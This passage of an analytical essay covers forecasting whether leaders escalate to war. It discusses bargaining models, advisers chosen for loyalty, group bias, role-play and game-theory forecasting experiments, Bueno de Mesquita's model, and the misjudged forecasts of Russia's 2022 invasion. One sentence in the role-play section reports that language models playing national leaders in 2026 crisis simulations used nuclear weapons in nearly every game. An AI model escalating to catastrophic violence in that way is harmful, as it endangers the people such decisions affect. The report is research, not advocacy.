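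The deal works only if money can replace whatever the leader would get from the war. A leader who wants to enrich his family may accept cash, but one who wants a place in history probably will not. The two sides also have to trust each other, because the leader could take the money and attack anyway, or give up power and be denied the reward. Jackson and Morelli (2009) note in *The Reasons for Wars* that any war of this kind stems from some failure to strike a contract with the leader. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003 but was on trial for war crimes within a few years, which gives other rulers reason to distrust such offers.

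A larger payment can also fail where a smaller one would prevent war. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, war destroys 10% of each country's wealth, the winner takes 10% of the loser's, and the aggressor has a bias of 4. A payment of 8 leaves the odds almost even and prevents the war. A payment of 10 raises the aggressor's chance of winning to 75%, so the aggressor does better by keeping the money and attacking.

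Politicians do respond to personal stakes of this sort. *No Kin In The Game* compares members of the United States Congress who had draft-age sons with members who had daughters of the same age, during the country's four twentieth-century wars with conscription. Having a draft-age son reduced support for conscription by 10% to 17%, and the support returned once the son was too old to serve. A child's sex is close to random, so the difference is hard to attribute to the legislators' politics. But these were votes on conscription by members of a large assembly, and no similar experiment exists for dictators.

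War can also harm dictators personally. They may not pay taxes for it or lose sons in it, but they can be killed if they are defeated. Saddam Hussein was hanged, whereas Lyndon Johnson retired to his ranch after Vietnam. If defeat would leave A's leader worse off by a further 0.3, the 40% chance of losing lowers the value of war by 0.12, from 0.73 to 0.61, and a bargain exists again. But a dictator who would be overthrown for making a concession has the same kind of personal reason to avoid a settlement. A forecaster who knows only that a leader is unaccountable therefore cannot tell how large the leader's bias is, or even whether it is above 1.

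### Quirks that nobody averages out

Leaders differ in what they privately stand to gain and what they personally fear. Some of these differences can cancel out in a group, and how much they do depends on how alike its members are.

Suppose that people's leanings towards or against escalation follow a bell curve, and measure them in standard deviations, the usual unit of how widely people vary. One person picked at random has a 2.3% chance of being at least two standard deviations more aggressive than the norm. Now let a group of *n* people adopt the average of its members' leanings, and let *r* be the correlation between any two members, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Then:

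variance of the group's choice = (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

For nine people whose leanings correlate at 0.5, the variance is 5/9, so the standard deviation is about 0.75. A choice two units from the norm is then about 2.7 standard deviations away, which has a probability of about 0.4%.

| Who decides | Chance of a choice at least two standard deviations more aggressive than the norm |
|---|---|
| One person | 2.3% |
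| Average of nine, correlation 0.9 | 1.8% |
| Average of nine, correlation 0.5 | 0.4% |
| Average of nine, correlation 0 | about one in a billion |

A leader who appoints eight like-minded confidants gets almost none of the benefit. Adding members doesn't help much either. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number would only reduce the chance to about 0.2%. If the leader's view counts for half and the other eight share the rest equally, the chance is about 0.6%.

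Consultation that averages members' views reduces extreme caution as much as extreme aggression. If every member has a veto, the most cautious member decides, so the group's choices also become more peaceful. In a group of nine with a correlation of 0.5 between members, that person is on average about one standard deviation more cautious than the norm.

If this reasoning is right, the identity of a leader should matter more where institutions are weak. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested this in a 2005 study of 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. They chose such deaths because their timing has little to do with the state of the economy. Economic growth changed after these deaths, most strongly in autocracies. Replacing a leader with one whose quality was a standard deviation higher raised annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

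*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) identifies 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. Once an attacker has fired a gun or set off a bomb, survival is largely luck. Hitler, for example, left a Munich beer hall in November 1939 thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded there. Countries where an autocrat died were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than countries where an autocrat survived, but the death of a democratic leader made no such difference. The results on war were weaker. Successful assassinations tended to intensify small conflicts already under way, and may have shortened large ones.

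The two studies support the claim that one autocrat's survival can change the course of a country. They are weaker evidence that different autocrats would make different decisions about war. An assassination removes a leader, but it also starts a struggle to succeed them and may provoke revenge, and either could intensify a conflict no matter who takes over. A failed attempt may also change a leader's behaviour, so the cases where the leader survived do not show what would have happened without an attack.

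Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state and government who held office between 1875 and 2004, and developed the work with Cali Ellis in the book *Why Leaders Fight* (2015). The leaders most likely to start militarised disputes and wars were former rebels and those who had served in the military without seeing combat. One plausible explanation is that former rebels have already taken a great risk and succeeded, while soldiers who never fought know how to use force but have not experienced its effects.

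Long before any crisis, a forecaster can find out whether a leader was once a rebel, but not the leader's reference point or private sense of honour. Countries do not choose leaders at random, however. A state that has just been through a revolution is more likely to have a former rebel in charge, as well as frightened neighbours and unsettled borders. Horowitz and Stam controlled for many such differences, but a forecaster who attributes the whole gap between former rebels and other leaders to biography may be counting the country's situation twice.

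### Advisers chosen for loyalty

Even a leader with ordinary aims needs accurate information, but an insecure ruler has a reason not to employ the people who could provide it. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a dictator's choice of a vizier, or chief minister. In the model, a competent vizier can better tell which plots against the ruler are likely to succeed, and so when to join one.

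In a simplified version, a plotter invites the vizier to betray the ruler. The plotter is strong with probability 0.3, in which case betrayal succeeds and is worth 2 to the vizier. If the plotter is weak, a vizier who betrays the ruler gets nothing. Staying loyal is worth 1. An incompetent vizier cannot tell whether the plotter is strong, so expects 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 from betrayal and stays loyal. A competent vizier can, and betrays the ruler whenever the plotter is strong.

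The competent vizier adds 30 percentage points to the ruler's risk of being overthrown. If good advice is worth a ten-point reduction in that risk, the ruler is better off with an incompetent one. A secure ruler, for whom only 2% of plotters are strong, would choose the competent vizier. Threats do not solve the problem, because a ruler can punish a traitor only if the betrayal fails. A ruler could double the reward for loyalty, but would have to pay it all the time.

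In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called the work a "toy model", useful for understanding events but impractical for precise forecasts. The model implies that the quality of a ruler's advisers should fall as the ruler's fear of a coup rises, so a purge of able officials is a reason to expect worse judgement later. But a ruler may also purge able officials to prepare for a war they had opposed, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

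### What bad information does to a decision

Flattery makes leaders more aggressive if they believe it. But a leader who knows that every report will be favourable learns nothing from the reports, and this lack of information can make the leader either more or less aggressive.

Suppose a leader is considering whether to seize a province, and an attack is worthwhile if the chance of victory is above 60%. The leader would win 80% of the time against a weak neighbour and 40% of the time against a strong one, and there is a 60% chance that the neighbour is weak. A leader with honest advisers attacks only a weak neighbour. A leader whose advisers always report weakness, and who ignores them for that reason, estimates the chance of victory at 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64% and attacks whether the neighbour is weak or strong. But if there is only a 40% chance that the neighbour is weak, the estimate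 falls to 56%, and this leader never attacks, even when the neighbour is weak and an attack would be worthwhile. A leader who believes advisers who always report weakness estimates the chance of victory at 80% and attacks in every case.

In all these cases except the one with honest advisers, the decision no longer depends on the neighbour's actual strength, so knowing that strength does not help an analyst predict the decision.

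In *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, the political scientist Tyler Jost (2023) distinguishes three ways of connecting a leader with the diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers who gather information. In integrated institutions, the agencies can reach the leader and can see and challenge each other's claims. In siloed institutions, each agency reports to the leader but shares little with the others, so nobody can correct a misleading report. In fragmented institutions, the agencies cannot get information to the leader at all. Jost argues that China was more prone to miscalculate when its institutions were fragmented or siloed. His three cases are the fear of a Nationalist invasion in 1962, the border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969, and the crisis over an American reconnaissance aircraft in 2001.

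Sometimes people inside the government had the information. Jost, in *Bureaucracies at War*, describes Chinese diplomats who quietly questioned how serious the Soviet threat was while Mao's government was attacking Soviet forces. When Pakistani troops crossed the line of control in Kashmir, Pakistani diplomats knew that other countries were unlikely to tolerate it. In both cases the institutions kept this knowledge from reaching the leader. Jost thinks leaders knowingly accept the risk of being poorly informed, because a bureaucracy that can inform them well can also threaten them. This is similar to Egorov and Sonin's reasoning, but applies to whole ministries.

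Jost also built a dataset of these institutions around the world from 1946 to 2015. In *Leaders, Bureaucracy, and Miscalculation in International Crisis*, he reports that states that included bureaucrats in the leader's decisions tended to do better in international crises than states that excluded them. This contradicts an older view, partly derived from Allison's work, that bureaucracies mainly distort policy. In *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Mastro summarises Jost as claiming that institutional design explains misjudgement better than regime type or the leader's personality. But design is hard to separate from personality when the leader designs the institutions, because a suspicious and reckless ruler may exclude the diplomats and also blunder for other reasons.

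Good advisers are not enough if the leader lacks the experience to supervise them. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, studied the balance of experience between leaders and their advisers. The two American wars against Iraq make a useful comparison because Dick Cheney, Colin Powell and Paul Wolfowitz served under both George H. W. Bush in 1991 and his son in 2003. The father had been an ambassador and director of the CIA, so he could judge what they told him and notice what they had left out. The son had much less foreign policy experience, so he was less able to supervise them. An analyst who looked only at the advisers' credentials would have expected similar decisions from the two administrations.

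### Personalist regimes

These problems should be worst in a personalist regime, an autocracy in which power rests with the leader personally rather than with a party, army or other institution. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, the political scientist Jessica Weeks (2012) tested whether such regimes start more conflicts. Earlier research had mostly compared democracies with autocracies as a whole, but Weeks divided autocracies by whether other members of the regime could remove the leader and whether those members were civilians or military officers.

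Two differences divide authoritarian regimes into four types: whether other elites can remove the leader, and whether the people in charge are civilians or soldiers. In the Soviet Union after Stalin, party officials could remove a leader, as they did Khrushchev in 1964. In Argentina under the junta, fellow officers had that power. No such group constrained Saddam Hussein, a civilian by career, or Idi Amin, a soldier, and regimes like theirs are called personalist. Weeks used measures of these differences to compare how often states started militarised disputes between 1946 and 1999. Personalist regimes and military juntas were more belligerent than democracies, while civilian regimes with a powerful elite were no more belligerent overall.

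The finding suggests that accountability does not require elections, since a dozen party officials seem to restrain a leader about as well as an electorate does. It also helps distinguish two explanations for why personalist leaders are aggressive. One is that nobody can stop them. The other, which Weeks also proposes, is that people who fight their way to personal power tend to believe that force works. Constraint alone does not guarantee peace, because the officers in a junta can remove a leader but are less sceptical of military action than civilians are.

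Weeks's comparison is observational, and danger from abroad may produce both strongmen and wars. A country with hostile neighbours is more likely to build a large army, from which a strongman can take power, and more likely to end up in a dispute whoever governs it. Comparing regimes that face similar rivals reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The finding is also more useful for ranking countries than for predicting a particular attack. Militarised disputes are rare, so the absolute risk can be small even when the relative difference is large. If personal rule doubled the chance of starting a dispute with a given rival from 1% a year to 2%, a forecaster who always predicted no dispute would still be right 98% of the time.

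### Groups can make the same mistakes

Sharing a decision among several people does not reliably improve it. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for what happens when members of a close group care more about agreeing than about deciding well. His best-known case was the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, when the United States landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba and Castro's forces quickly defeated them. Some of Kennedy's advisers had serious doubts but kept quiet in the decisive meetings. Janis contrasted this with the Cuban missile crisis eighteen months later, when Kennedy encouraged many of the same people to disagree openly and sometimes stayed away from meetings so that they would speak freely.

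Janis chose cases whose outcomes he already knew, and a bad outcome makes almost any discussion look careless. In 1998, James Esser reviewed twenty-five years of research on groupthink and found mixed evidence, with weak support for the idea that close-knit groups were most at risk.

There is stronger evidence for group polarisation, in which discussion moves a group further in the direction it already leans. In 1961 James Stoner found that groups made riskier choices after discussion than their members had made alone, and later studies showed that cautious groups could become more cautious. A small amount of polarisation can undo the benefit of averaging. In the example of nine people whose leanings correlate at 0.5, the chance of an extremely aggressive choice was 0.4%. If discussion exaggerated the group's average leaning by a little over a third, the chance would rise to 2.3%, the same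 as for one person.

The most direct tests of foreign-policy biases in groups are three large experiments reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022). They examined three tendencies that make people more hawkish: reactive devaluation (thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it), the intentionality bias (readily assuming that someone who caused harm meant to), and the willingness to gamble to avoid a loss, as prospect theory predicts. Groups showed these biases as strongly as individuals did. It made no significant difference whether the group had a hierarchy or its members decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

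Kertzer applied the results to Ukraine a few weeks after the invasion. In *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (Harvard Gazette, 2022), he said that Putin might take greater military risks because the war was going worse than Putin had expected, and that deliberating with a group was unlikely to reduce this tendency. His co-author Carly Wayne said that the research challenged the idea of groups as "a panacea for improving decision-making".

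The averaging calculation and these experiments are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Suppose everyone shares a bias that moves them half a standard deviation towards aggression. One decision-maker then has a 6.7% chance of choosing something at least two standard deviations above the old norm. The average of nine people whose leanings correlate at 0.5 has a 2.2% chance. The group's choices vary less but are just as biased on average. Kertzer and colleagues measured how much a bias shifted the average choice, so their results don't show whether groups make fewer extreme choices. Brad LeVeck, one of those colleagues, had argued with Neil Narang in 2017 that democracies fight each other less partly because larger groups make fewer errors in bargaining.

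The experiments also lacked much of what determines whether real advisers are useful. In a group formed for a study, no intelligence chief has information that the others need, and nobody risks prison for disagreeing. The experiments show that discussion by itself does not remove common biases, but they do not test what happens when a finance minister can refuse to pay for a war.

### More aggressive or harder to predict

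Centralisation makes leaders' aggressiveness more variable, and this alone produces more escalation. In most crises the typical decision-maker would hold back, so only an unusually aggressive one escalates. If escalation takes a leaning towards it two standard deviations above the norm, one person escalates 2.3% of the time and a group of nine acting on its average leaning does so 0.4% of the time, although neither is more aggressive on average. In the rarer crises where the typical decision-maker would escalate, centralisation makes escalation less likely. If holding back takes a leaning one standard deviation below the norm, one person holds back 16% of the time and the group 9%.

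Weeks's findings suggest that personalist leaders are also more aggressive on average, though part of this comes from how they reach power rather than from the lack of constraint afterwards. So a cautious official who inherits complete control may still use it cautiously. For other centralised leadership, such as a prime minister with a weak cabinet, it is safer to assume greater variability than greater aggression.

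Whether such leaders are harder to predict depends on what the forecaster knows. They are harder to predict from the interests of their country, because their private gains, quirks and misinformation all enter the decision. But a forecaster who understands the one person who matters has less left to discover than a forecaster who studies a committee. Jackson and Morelli point out that a country made up of rational individuals can be inconsistent as a whole. Suppose three ministers, who decide by majority vote, rank their options in a crisis as follows:

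| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Air strike | Blockade | Talks |
| 2 | Blockade | Talks | Air strike |
| 3 | Talks | Air strike | Blockade |

Suppose different majorities of a cabinet's ministers prefer an air strike to a blockade, a blockade to talks, and talks to an air strike. If the ministers first vote between the strike and the blockade, and then between the winner and talks, they end up with talks. If they first vote between the blockade and talks, and then between the winner and the strike, they end up with the strike. A forecaster who knew every minister's preferences would still have to find out who sets the order of the votes.

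## How forecasts of leaders' decisions have fared

Most of the research described so far tested one part of the rational-actor model at a time, such as a motive or a bias. A forecaster has to combine the parts and name a decision before the leader makes it, and few researchers have checked how well people do this. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, wrote to game theorists, who study how rational players respond to one another, at 474 addresses and asked for evidence that their theory could predict real conflicts. None of the eighteen replies contained substantive evidence. Green also ran his own tests.

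### Game theorists against students

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of forecasting decisions in six real conflicts, each between a small number of people with a lot at stake. Game theorists read descriptions of the conflicts and chose the most likely decision from a short list. People with no special knowledge did the same using unaided judgement. Other participants, mostly students, acted out the conflicts in groups. Each person was given one role and met and negotiated with the other parties, usually for an hour or less, and Green counted the group's decision as its forecast. These predictions are called role-play forecasts.

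The role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37%, and the people using unaided judgement 28%. Guessing would have been right 27% of the time.

The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement comes from one conflict, in which a drug company's directors had to decide what to do about a controversial drug and nobody represented the consumers. The game theorists were right about this conflict 84% of the time, against 76% for the role-players and 34% for unaided judgement. The other five conflicts all involved people dealing with each other. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong recalculated the averages without the drug company. The game theorists then scored 28%, the same as guessing, while the role-players scored 61%. Green mentions a possible explanation from the economist Herbert Gintis, that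 people behave like the self-interested actors of standard theory in anonymous markets, but quite differently when they deal with a particular opponent.

Paul Goodwin and other commentators suggested that game theorists might forecast some types of conflict better than others. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore checked which kinds of conflict game theorists had chosen for their own predictions and added three cases of those kinds. He dropped the drug company case, which left eight conflicts. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

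| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand financial support from the government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners dispute revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer seeks to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
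| Managers at British Steel argue over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists did better on the three new conflicts than on the old ones, but across all eight they were only as accurate as the students who used their own judgement. The role-players were more accurate than the game theorists in all eight. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 2⁸, or about 0.4%. The gap widened when each group's most common answer was taken as its forecast: the role-players were then correct in seven of the eight conflicts, and the game theorists in three.

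Few people expected this. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and conflict specialists how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

However, the experiments tested the forecasts of game theorists rather than game theory itself. Green found no evidence that any of them had built a formal model. In the 2002 study, five economics students rated how far the explanations given with the forecasts applied game theory, and the average rating was 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Forecasts rated 3 or higher were right 42% of the time and the others 37%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A forecaster who had estimated each party's aims and beliefs and then calculated expected utilities might have done better, or might have made the same mistakes.

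Only 21 of the 558 game theorists whom Green first approached sent any forecasts. Armstrong thought this helped game theory, because the most capable and interested people were the most likely to volunteer. But Armstrong had a stake in the study. He and his colleagues had collected 119 of its 158 role-play forecasts, and he had told Green that the *International Journal of Forecasting* would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' concerns. Armstrong invited game theorists to suggest conflicts that would suit them better, and says nobody did.

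For predicting escalation, the choice of conflicts matters more than any of this. Only the dispute over the Euphrates came close to war. In 1975 Syria was filling the reservoir behind a dam on the river, which reduced the flow into Iraq. Both countries had massed troops on their border when Saudi Arabia brought them together to negotiate. Participants had to predict whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water. Syria released the water. Someone who predicted peace in every crisis would have scored 100% on this question and beaten the role-players.

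The method tends to exclude wars. Participants must not recognise the conflict, and many people would recognise the Cuban missile crisis even if it were disguised. Green also needed enough information to describe each conflict fairly. He could talk to the people involved in two of the conflicts, but a government planning an invasion would not give such interviews.

### Acting a part and imagining one

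Considering the other side's point of view does not by itself explain why role-players forecast better. In an experiment described in *Role Thinking*, participants thought about how each party would see the conflict but did not act it out. Naval postgraduate students, who counted as experts, predicted the decisions correctly 31% of the time and second-year university students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups who acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60% of the time.

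Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compares 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. The experts were little more accurate than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. More experienced experts were no more accurate than less experienced ones.

The most likely explanation is that role-players have to respond to each other. A union leader who arrives ready to compromise may become stubborn after an insulting offer, and the employer then has to respond to that. An analyst working alone must imagine each of these steps, and an early error affects all the later ones. Armstrong describes a case where this mattered, a royalty negotiation between a journal's publisher and the institute behind the journal. Before the talks, the forecast chance that they would end in cancellation of the contract was 12% from unaided judgement and 42% from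 role-playing. A simple cost-benefit calculation would have predicted agreement, because cancellation would hurt both sides, but the contract was cancelled.

Role-play's value is less clear when one leader decides alone or with a few confidants. Its advantage is largest when parties interact, and game theorists did slightly better in the drug company case, where the parties did not interact. A student playing an ageing autocrat also keeps a student's attitude to risk unless the role description specifies a different one. If it does, the forecast depends on whoever wrote the description, who has to guess the leader's type like any other analyst.

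Language models could play the parts more cheaply, but there is no good evidence yet that they can stand in for leaders. In crisis simulations that Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in 2026, models playing national leaders used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, though no real leader has used them since 1945. The crises were invented, so nobody could compare the models' choices with real leaders' decisions.

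### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has made the boldest claims for prediction based on rational actors. He uses a formal model with numbers for every player, unlike Green's game theorists. According to Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*, he asks experts which outcome each player prefers, how much each cares about the issue, and how much influence each can exert. Experts who disagree sharply about the likely outcome can often agree on these inputs. He does not ask about the history of the conflict, the local culture or what the experts think will happen.

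A reader can work through a simplified form of the older version of the model, which he developed in the 1980s, by hand. Suppose a government is deciding how far to escalate against a neighbour, on a scale from 0 (no military action) to 100 (a full invasion). Each player's weight in the decision is its influence multiplied by its salience, which is how much it cares about the issue compared with other business.

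| Player | Preferred position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Foreign ministry | 30 | 20 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Army | 40 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Leader | 80 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |

The initial forecast is the weighted median, the position at which the running total of weight, counted from one end of the scale, passes half the total. The total weight is 130, so half is 65. Counting from the bottom, the finance and foreign ministries together have 36, and the army brings the running total to 76. The forecast is therefore the army's position, 40. No other position on the scale could beat it in a vote by weight.

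The players then try to move each other. Each one estimates what would happen if it challenged another, assuming that everyone else would back whichever of the two was closer to their own view, and would back it more strongly the greater the difference. If the leader challenges the finance ministry, the army and the foreign ministry both prefer the ministry's position, but the army only slightly:

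support for the leader = 54 × 70 = 3,780

support for the finance ministry = 20 × 70 + 40 × 10 + 16 × 30 = 2,280

leader's chance of winning = 3,780 / 6,060 = about 62%

The finance ministry can expect to lose, and given its low salience, it may not think the issue worth a fight. If it agrees to meet the leader halfway, at 45, it moves past the army, and the weighted median shifts from 40 to 45. The full model runs this calculation for every pair of players at once. A player with several serious offers takes the one that requires it to move least, and a new round begins from the new positions. According to *Predicting Politics* (thirdwave, 2022), bargaining stops when the players expect to lose more than they would gain from further talks. The median at that point is the forecast.

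The model also needs each player's attitude to risk. The experts do not supply this, so the model calculates it from the players' positions. It treats a player as more cautious the closer that player stays to the position where it would be safest from challenges.

These calculations can add a good deal when many players have influence, because few people could intuit how a shift by the finance ministry would affect the result. They add much less when one person decides. If the leader's influence were 100 instead of 60, the leader's weight would be 90, against 76 for everyone else together, and the weighted median would be 80 whatever the others wanted. The forecast would then repeat the position that the experts had assigned to the leader, which is what outsiders find hardest to know about an autocrat.

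### The claim of 90% accuracy

Bueno de Mesquita has claimed that about 90% of his forecasts are correct. Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game* credits him with predicting who would succeed Leonid Brezhnev, the Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland, the Tiananmen Square massacre and the Persian Gulf War. Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, also gives a figure of 90% in *The New Nostradamus*, a magazine profile. His figure covers scores of issues on which the agency compared Bueno de Mesquita's model with its own specialists. Feder says the agency recorded the forecasts before the events happened.

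That is better evidence than a list of successes. The profile puts the number of predictions at more than 2,000, and someone who was right only half the time would have a thousand successes to choose from. Outsiders cannot calculate the success rate without a complete, dated list of the forecasts and a rule for deciding which were right. Much of the work was for companies and government agencies, which have little reason to publish it. Bueno de Mesquita answers that he has also published papers about events that had not yet happened, which anyone can check. But authors and journals choose which forecasts to publish, so the success rate in those papers may differ from the rate for all his work.

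A 90% accuracy rate also means little without a comparison, because most governments continue most policies and most crises end without war. If any newspaper reader would have answered 88 of 100 questions correctly, a model that got 90 right would have added very little. The CIA's comparison of the model with its own analysts is therefore more informative than the 90% figure, if both answered the same questions in equal detail.

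In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, Scholz, Calbert and Smith, who worked for an Australian defence research organisation, set out to explain how the model works. They note his significant claims of accuracy and the large amount of press coverage those claims attracted. Bueno de Mesquita has himself described a check on the model's inputs. He told Science News that after he had written a report with the CIA's experts, he asked his students to collect the same information from news reports, and that over 90% of them got the same results. This suggests that the inputs do not depend on secrets or on one expert's opinion, but it does not show that the results were right.

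*An Application of Expected Utility Modeling and Game Theory in IR* (Özdamar 2019) applies the model to the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme, with analyses from December 2005, September 2006 and March 2007. The last analysis suggested that all the major international actors would come to support a position close to that of the United States. Özdamar considers all three forecasts consistent with what happened, but this is his own assessment, made years after the events. The forecasts also concern the positions of many governments in a long negotiation, so they are little evidence that the model can predict whether one leader will order an attack.

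Bueno de Mesquita later replaced the old model, and in *Predicting Policy Choices* he tests the old and new versions on data he describes as especially demanding for both. He accepts that in real politics nobody can say in advance how many times a game will be repeated or whether the payoffs will change between rounds. Green's experiments did not include either version, so there is no direct comparison between the model and role-play.

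### The experts who expected no invasion of Ukraine

Russia began massing troops near Ukraine in the autumn of 2021 and invaded on 24 February 2022. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, surveyed expert forecasts from the months between, mainly English-language ones by scholars of war, military analysts and specialists on Russia and Eastern Europe. Most of these experts had thought a full-scale invasion unlikely, and many, possibly a large majority, gave its enormous costs as the reason. Driedger and Polianskii say they had thought the same.

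The forecasters described in detail how an invasion would hurt Russia. Several expected that Russia would struggle to occupy and govern a large part of Ukraine, and the head of a Ukraine research centre at the Russian Academy of Sciences predicted another Afghanistan. Others stressed the harm to Russia if Western governments restricted its energy exports or cut it off from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. Many thought casualties and economic decline would weaken Putin's hold on power, which they took to be his main concern. A report by Kagan and colleagues for the Institute for the Study of War listed the problems he would face and concluded that he was "very unlikely to launch an invasion".

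The forecasters were largely right about how much Russia would lose by invading Ukraine. It lost many soldiers, a lot of money and much of its standing abroad. The Russian government had plenty of information before the invasion that pointed to such losses. Western governments had imposed sanctions after the seizure of Crimea in 2014 and had kept most of them in place despite Brexit and the election of Donald Trump. Ukraine had invested heavily in its army, and its people had become much more hostile to Russia. So the forecasters' mistake was in how they inferred Russia's decision from the losses they expected.

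According to Driedger and Polianskii, the forecasts underestimated both Russian leaders' willingness to take risks and their misplaced certainty. Driedger's own research found that the Russian government had accepted more risk in each successive operation, from Georgia in 2008 through Crimea and eastern Ukraine in 2014 to the invasion of 2022. Russian leaders also seem to have thought that Europe depended too much on Russian energy to impose severe sanctions. They left large reserves in Western institutions, which quickly froze them, and Foreign Minister Lavrov said afterwards that nobody could have predicted such sanctions. Officials who defected said that subordinates routinely told leaders what they thought the leaders wanted to hear.

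Overoptimism and a taste for risk can together lead to an attack when neither would alone. In the earliest example, attacking is worth 100*p* − 60 to the leader, so if the true chance of victory is 50%, the expected value is −10. A leader who is somewhat too optimistic and puts the chance at 57% still expects −3 and does not attack. A leader who knows the true odds but likes risk enough to accept an expected loss of up to 5 does not attack either. A leader with both traits expects a loss of 3, will accept up to 5, and attacks, even though an analyst who examined each trait separately would have dismissed both.

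Driedger and Polianskii mainly criticize how analysts applied cost-benefit reasoning, not the reasoning itself. Analysts filled in the model with whatever they had most evidence about. Years of research portrayed Russia's rulers as corrupt, careful to limit the risks of military operations and preoccupied with staying in power, all of which suggested they would be cautious. There was little evidence of recklessness or self-deception, and some forecasters took this as a sign that the danger did not exist. One wrote that Russia's government clearly understood the risks and had made a careful cost-benefit analysis, which nobody outside it could have known. An expected-utility model can include risk acceptance, mistaken beliefs, a very high value on Ukraine or a fear of losing it for good. Driedger and Polianskii allow that Putin may instead have acted from anger or from a sense of what was appropriate,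 which such models capture less well.

Other forecasters were more guarded. Henry Hale, a specialist on Russian public opinion, argued that the likely domestic effects of war would deter Putin if he understood them. The economist Sergei Guriev warned that war might have benefits that outsiders didn't know about. Driedger and Polianskii consider such forecasts more successful because the forecasters stated their assumptions and considered several causes. But a forecast is hard to score if its caveats have no probabilities. Someone who writes that war is unlikely unless Putin has misunderstood the situation cannot easily be wrong, and a minister deciding whether to evacuate an embassy still has to guess how likely the misunderstanding is.

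The diagnosis also benefits from hindsight. Nobody had measured the trend in Russian risk-taking before 2022, and the invasion is its highest point. The earlier operations could have supported the opposite conclusion, since Russia had kept each of them limited and had largely got what it wanted. Driedger and Polianskii admit that evidence for both factors was scarce at the time, and say that their survey was not a systematic sample.

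### Bad judgement or bad luck

Tuncdogan, writing in December 2025, emphasized Putin's entrenchment. An entrenched ruler is less likely to lose office over a costly war, so the threat to the regime that so many forecasts relied on may have looked small from inside the Kremlin. Long rule can also make a leader overconfident, since few officials still object. Entrenchment would then explain both risk acceptance and misplaced certainty, and it is more useful to forecasters than either because it was visible years before the invasion. But Putin was nearly as entrenched in 2019 as in 2022, so although entrenchment can help explain why he was dangerous, it doesn't explain the timing of his attack.

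Others, including Mearsheimer and Rosato, hold that the decision was rational but turned out badly. Russia's enemies made some of the same mistakes, which supports their view. American as well as Russian security officials vastly overestimated the Russian army relative to Ukraine's, and the forecasts that Driedger and Polianskii surveyed did not predict that Ukraine would stop an advance on Kyiv outright. Russia also had some reason to expect mild sanctions. The measures taken since 2014 had cost it an estimated 2.5% to 3% of annual output, but had largely spared oil and gas. Work on the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline to Germany had started only a year after Russia seized Crimea, and in the winter of 2021 German leaders did not publicly threaten to cancel it.

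The failure of the invasion is only moderate evidence that Putin was badly informed. Suppose we thought it equally likely that he was well informed, with a 70% chance of success, and that he was badly informed, with a real chance of only 20%. The invasion would fail 30% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, so its failure raises the probability that he was badly informed from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. How he reached the decision is better evidence. Western officials reported that even supposedly prominent Russian security advisers were startled to hear views that Putin had expressed to foreigners. They would not have been so surprised if he had tested his assumptions on them.

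The dispute matters less for prediction than for judging Putin. In either account, a forecaster needed Putin's estimate of the odds, but the experts used their own instead.

### What the crowd did differently

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates for future events, were less confident of peace. Their combined probability of a Russian invasion was 35% on 12 December 2021, 52% on 18 January 2022 and 89% on 22 February, two days before the full-scale attack.

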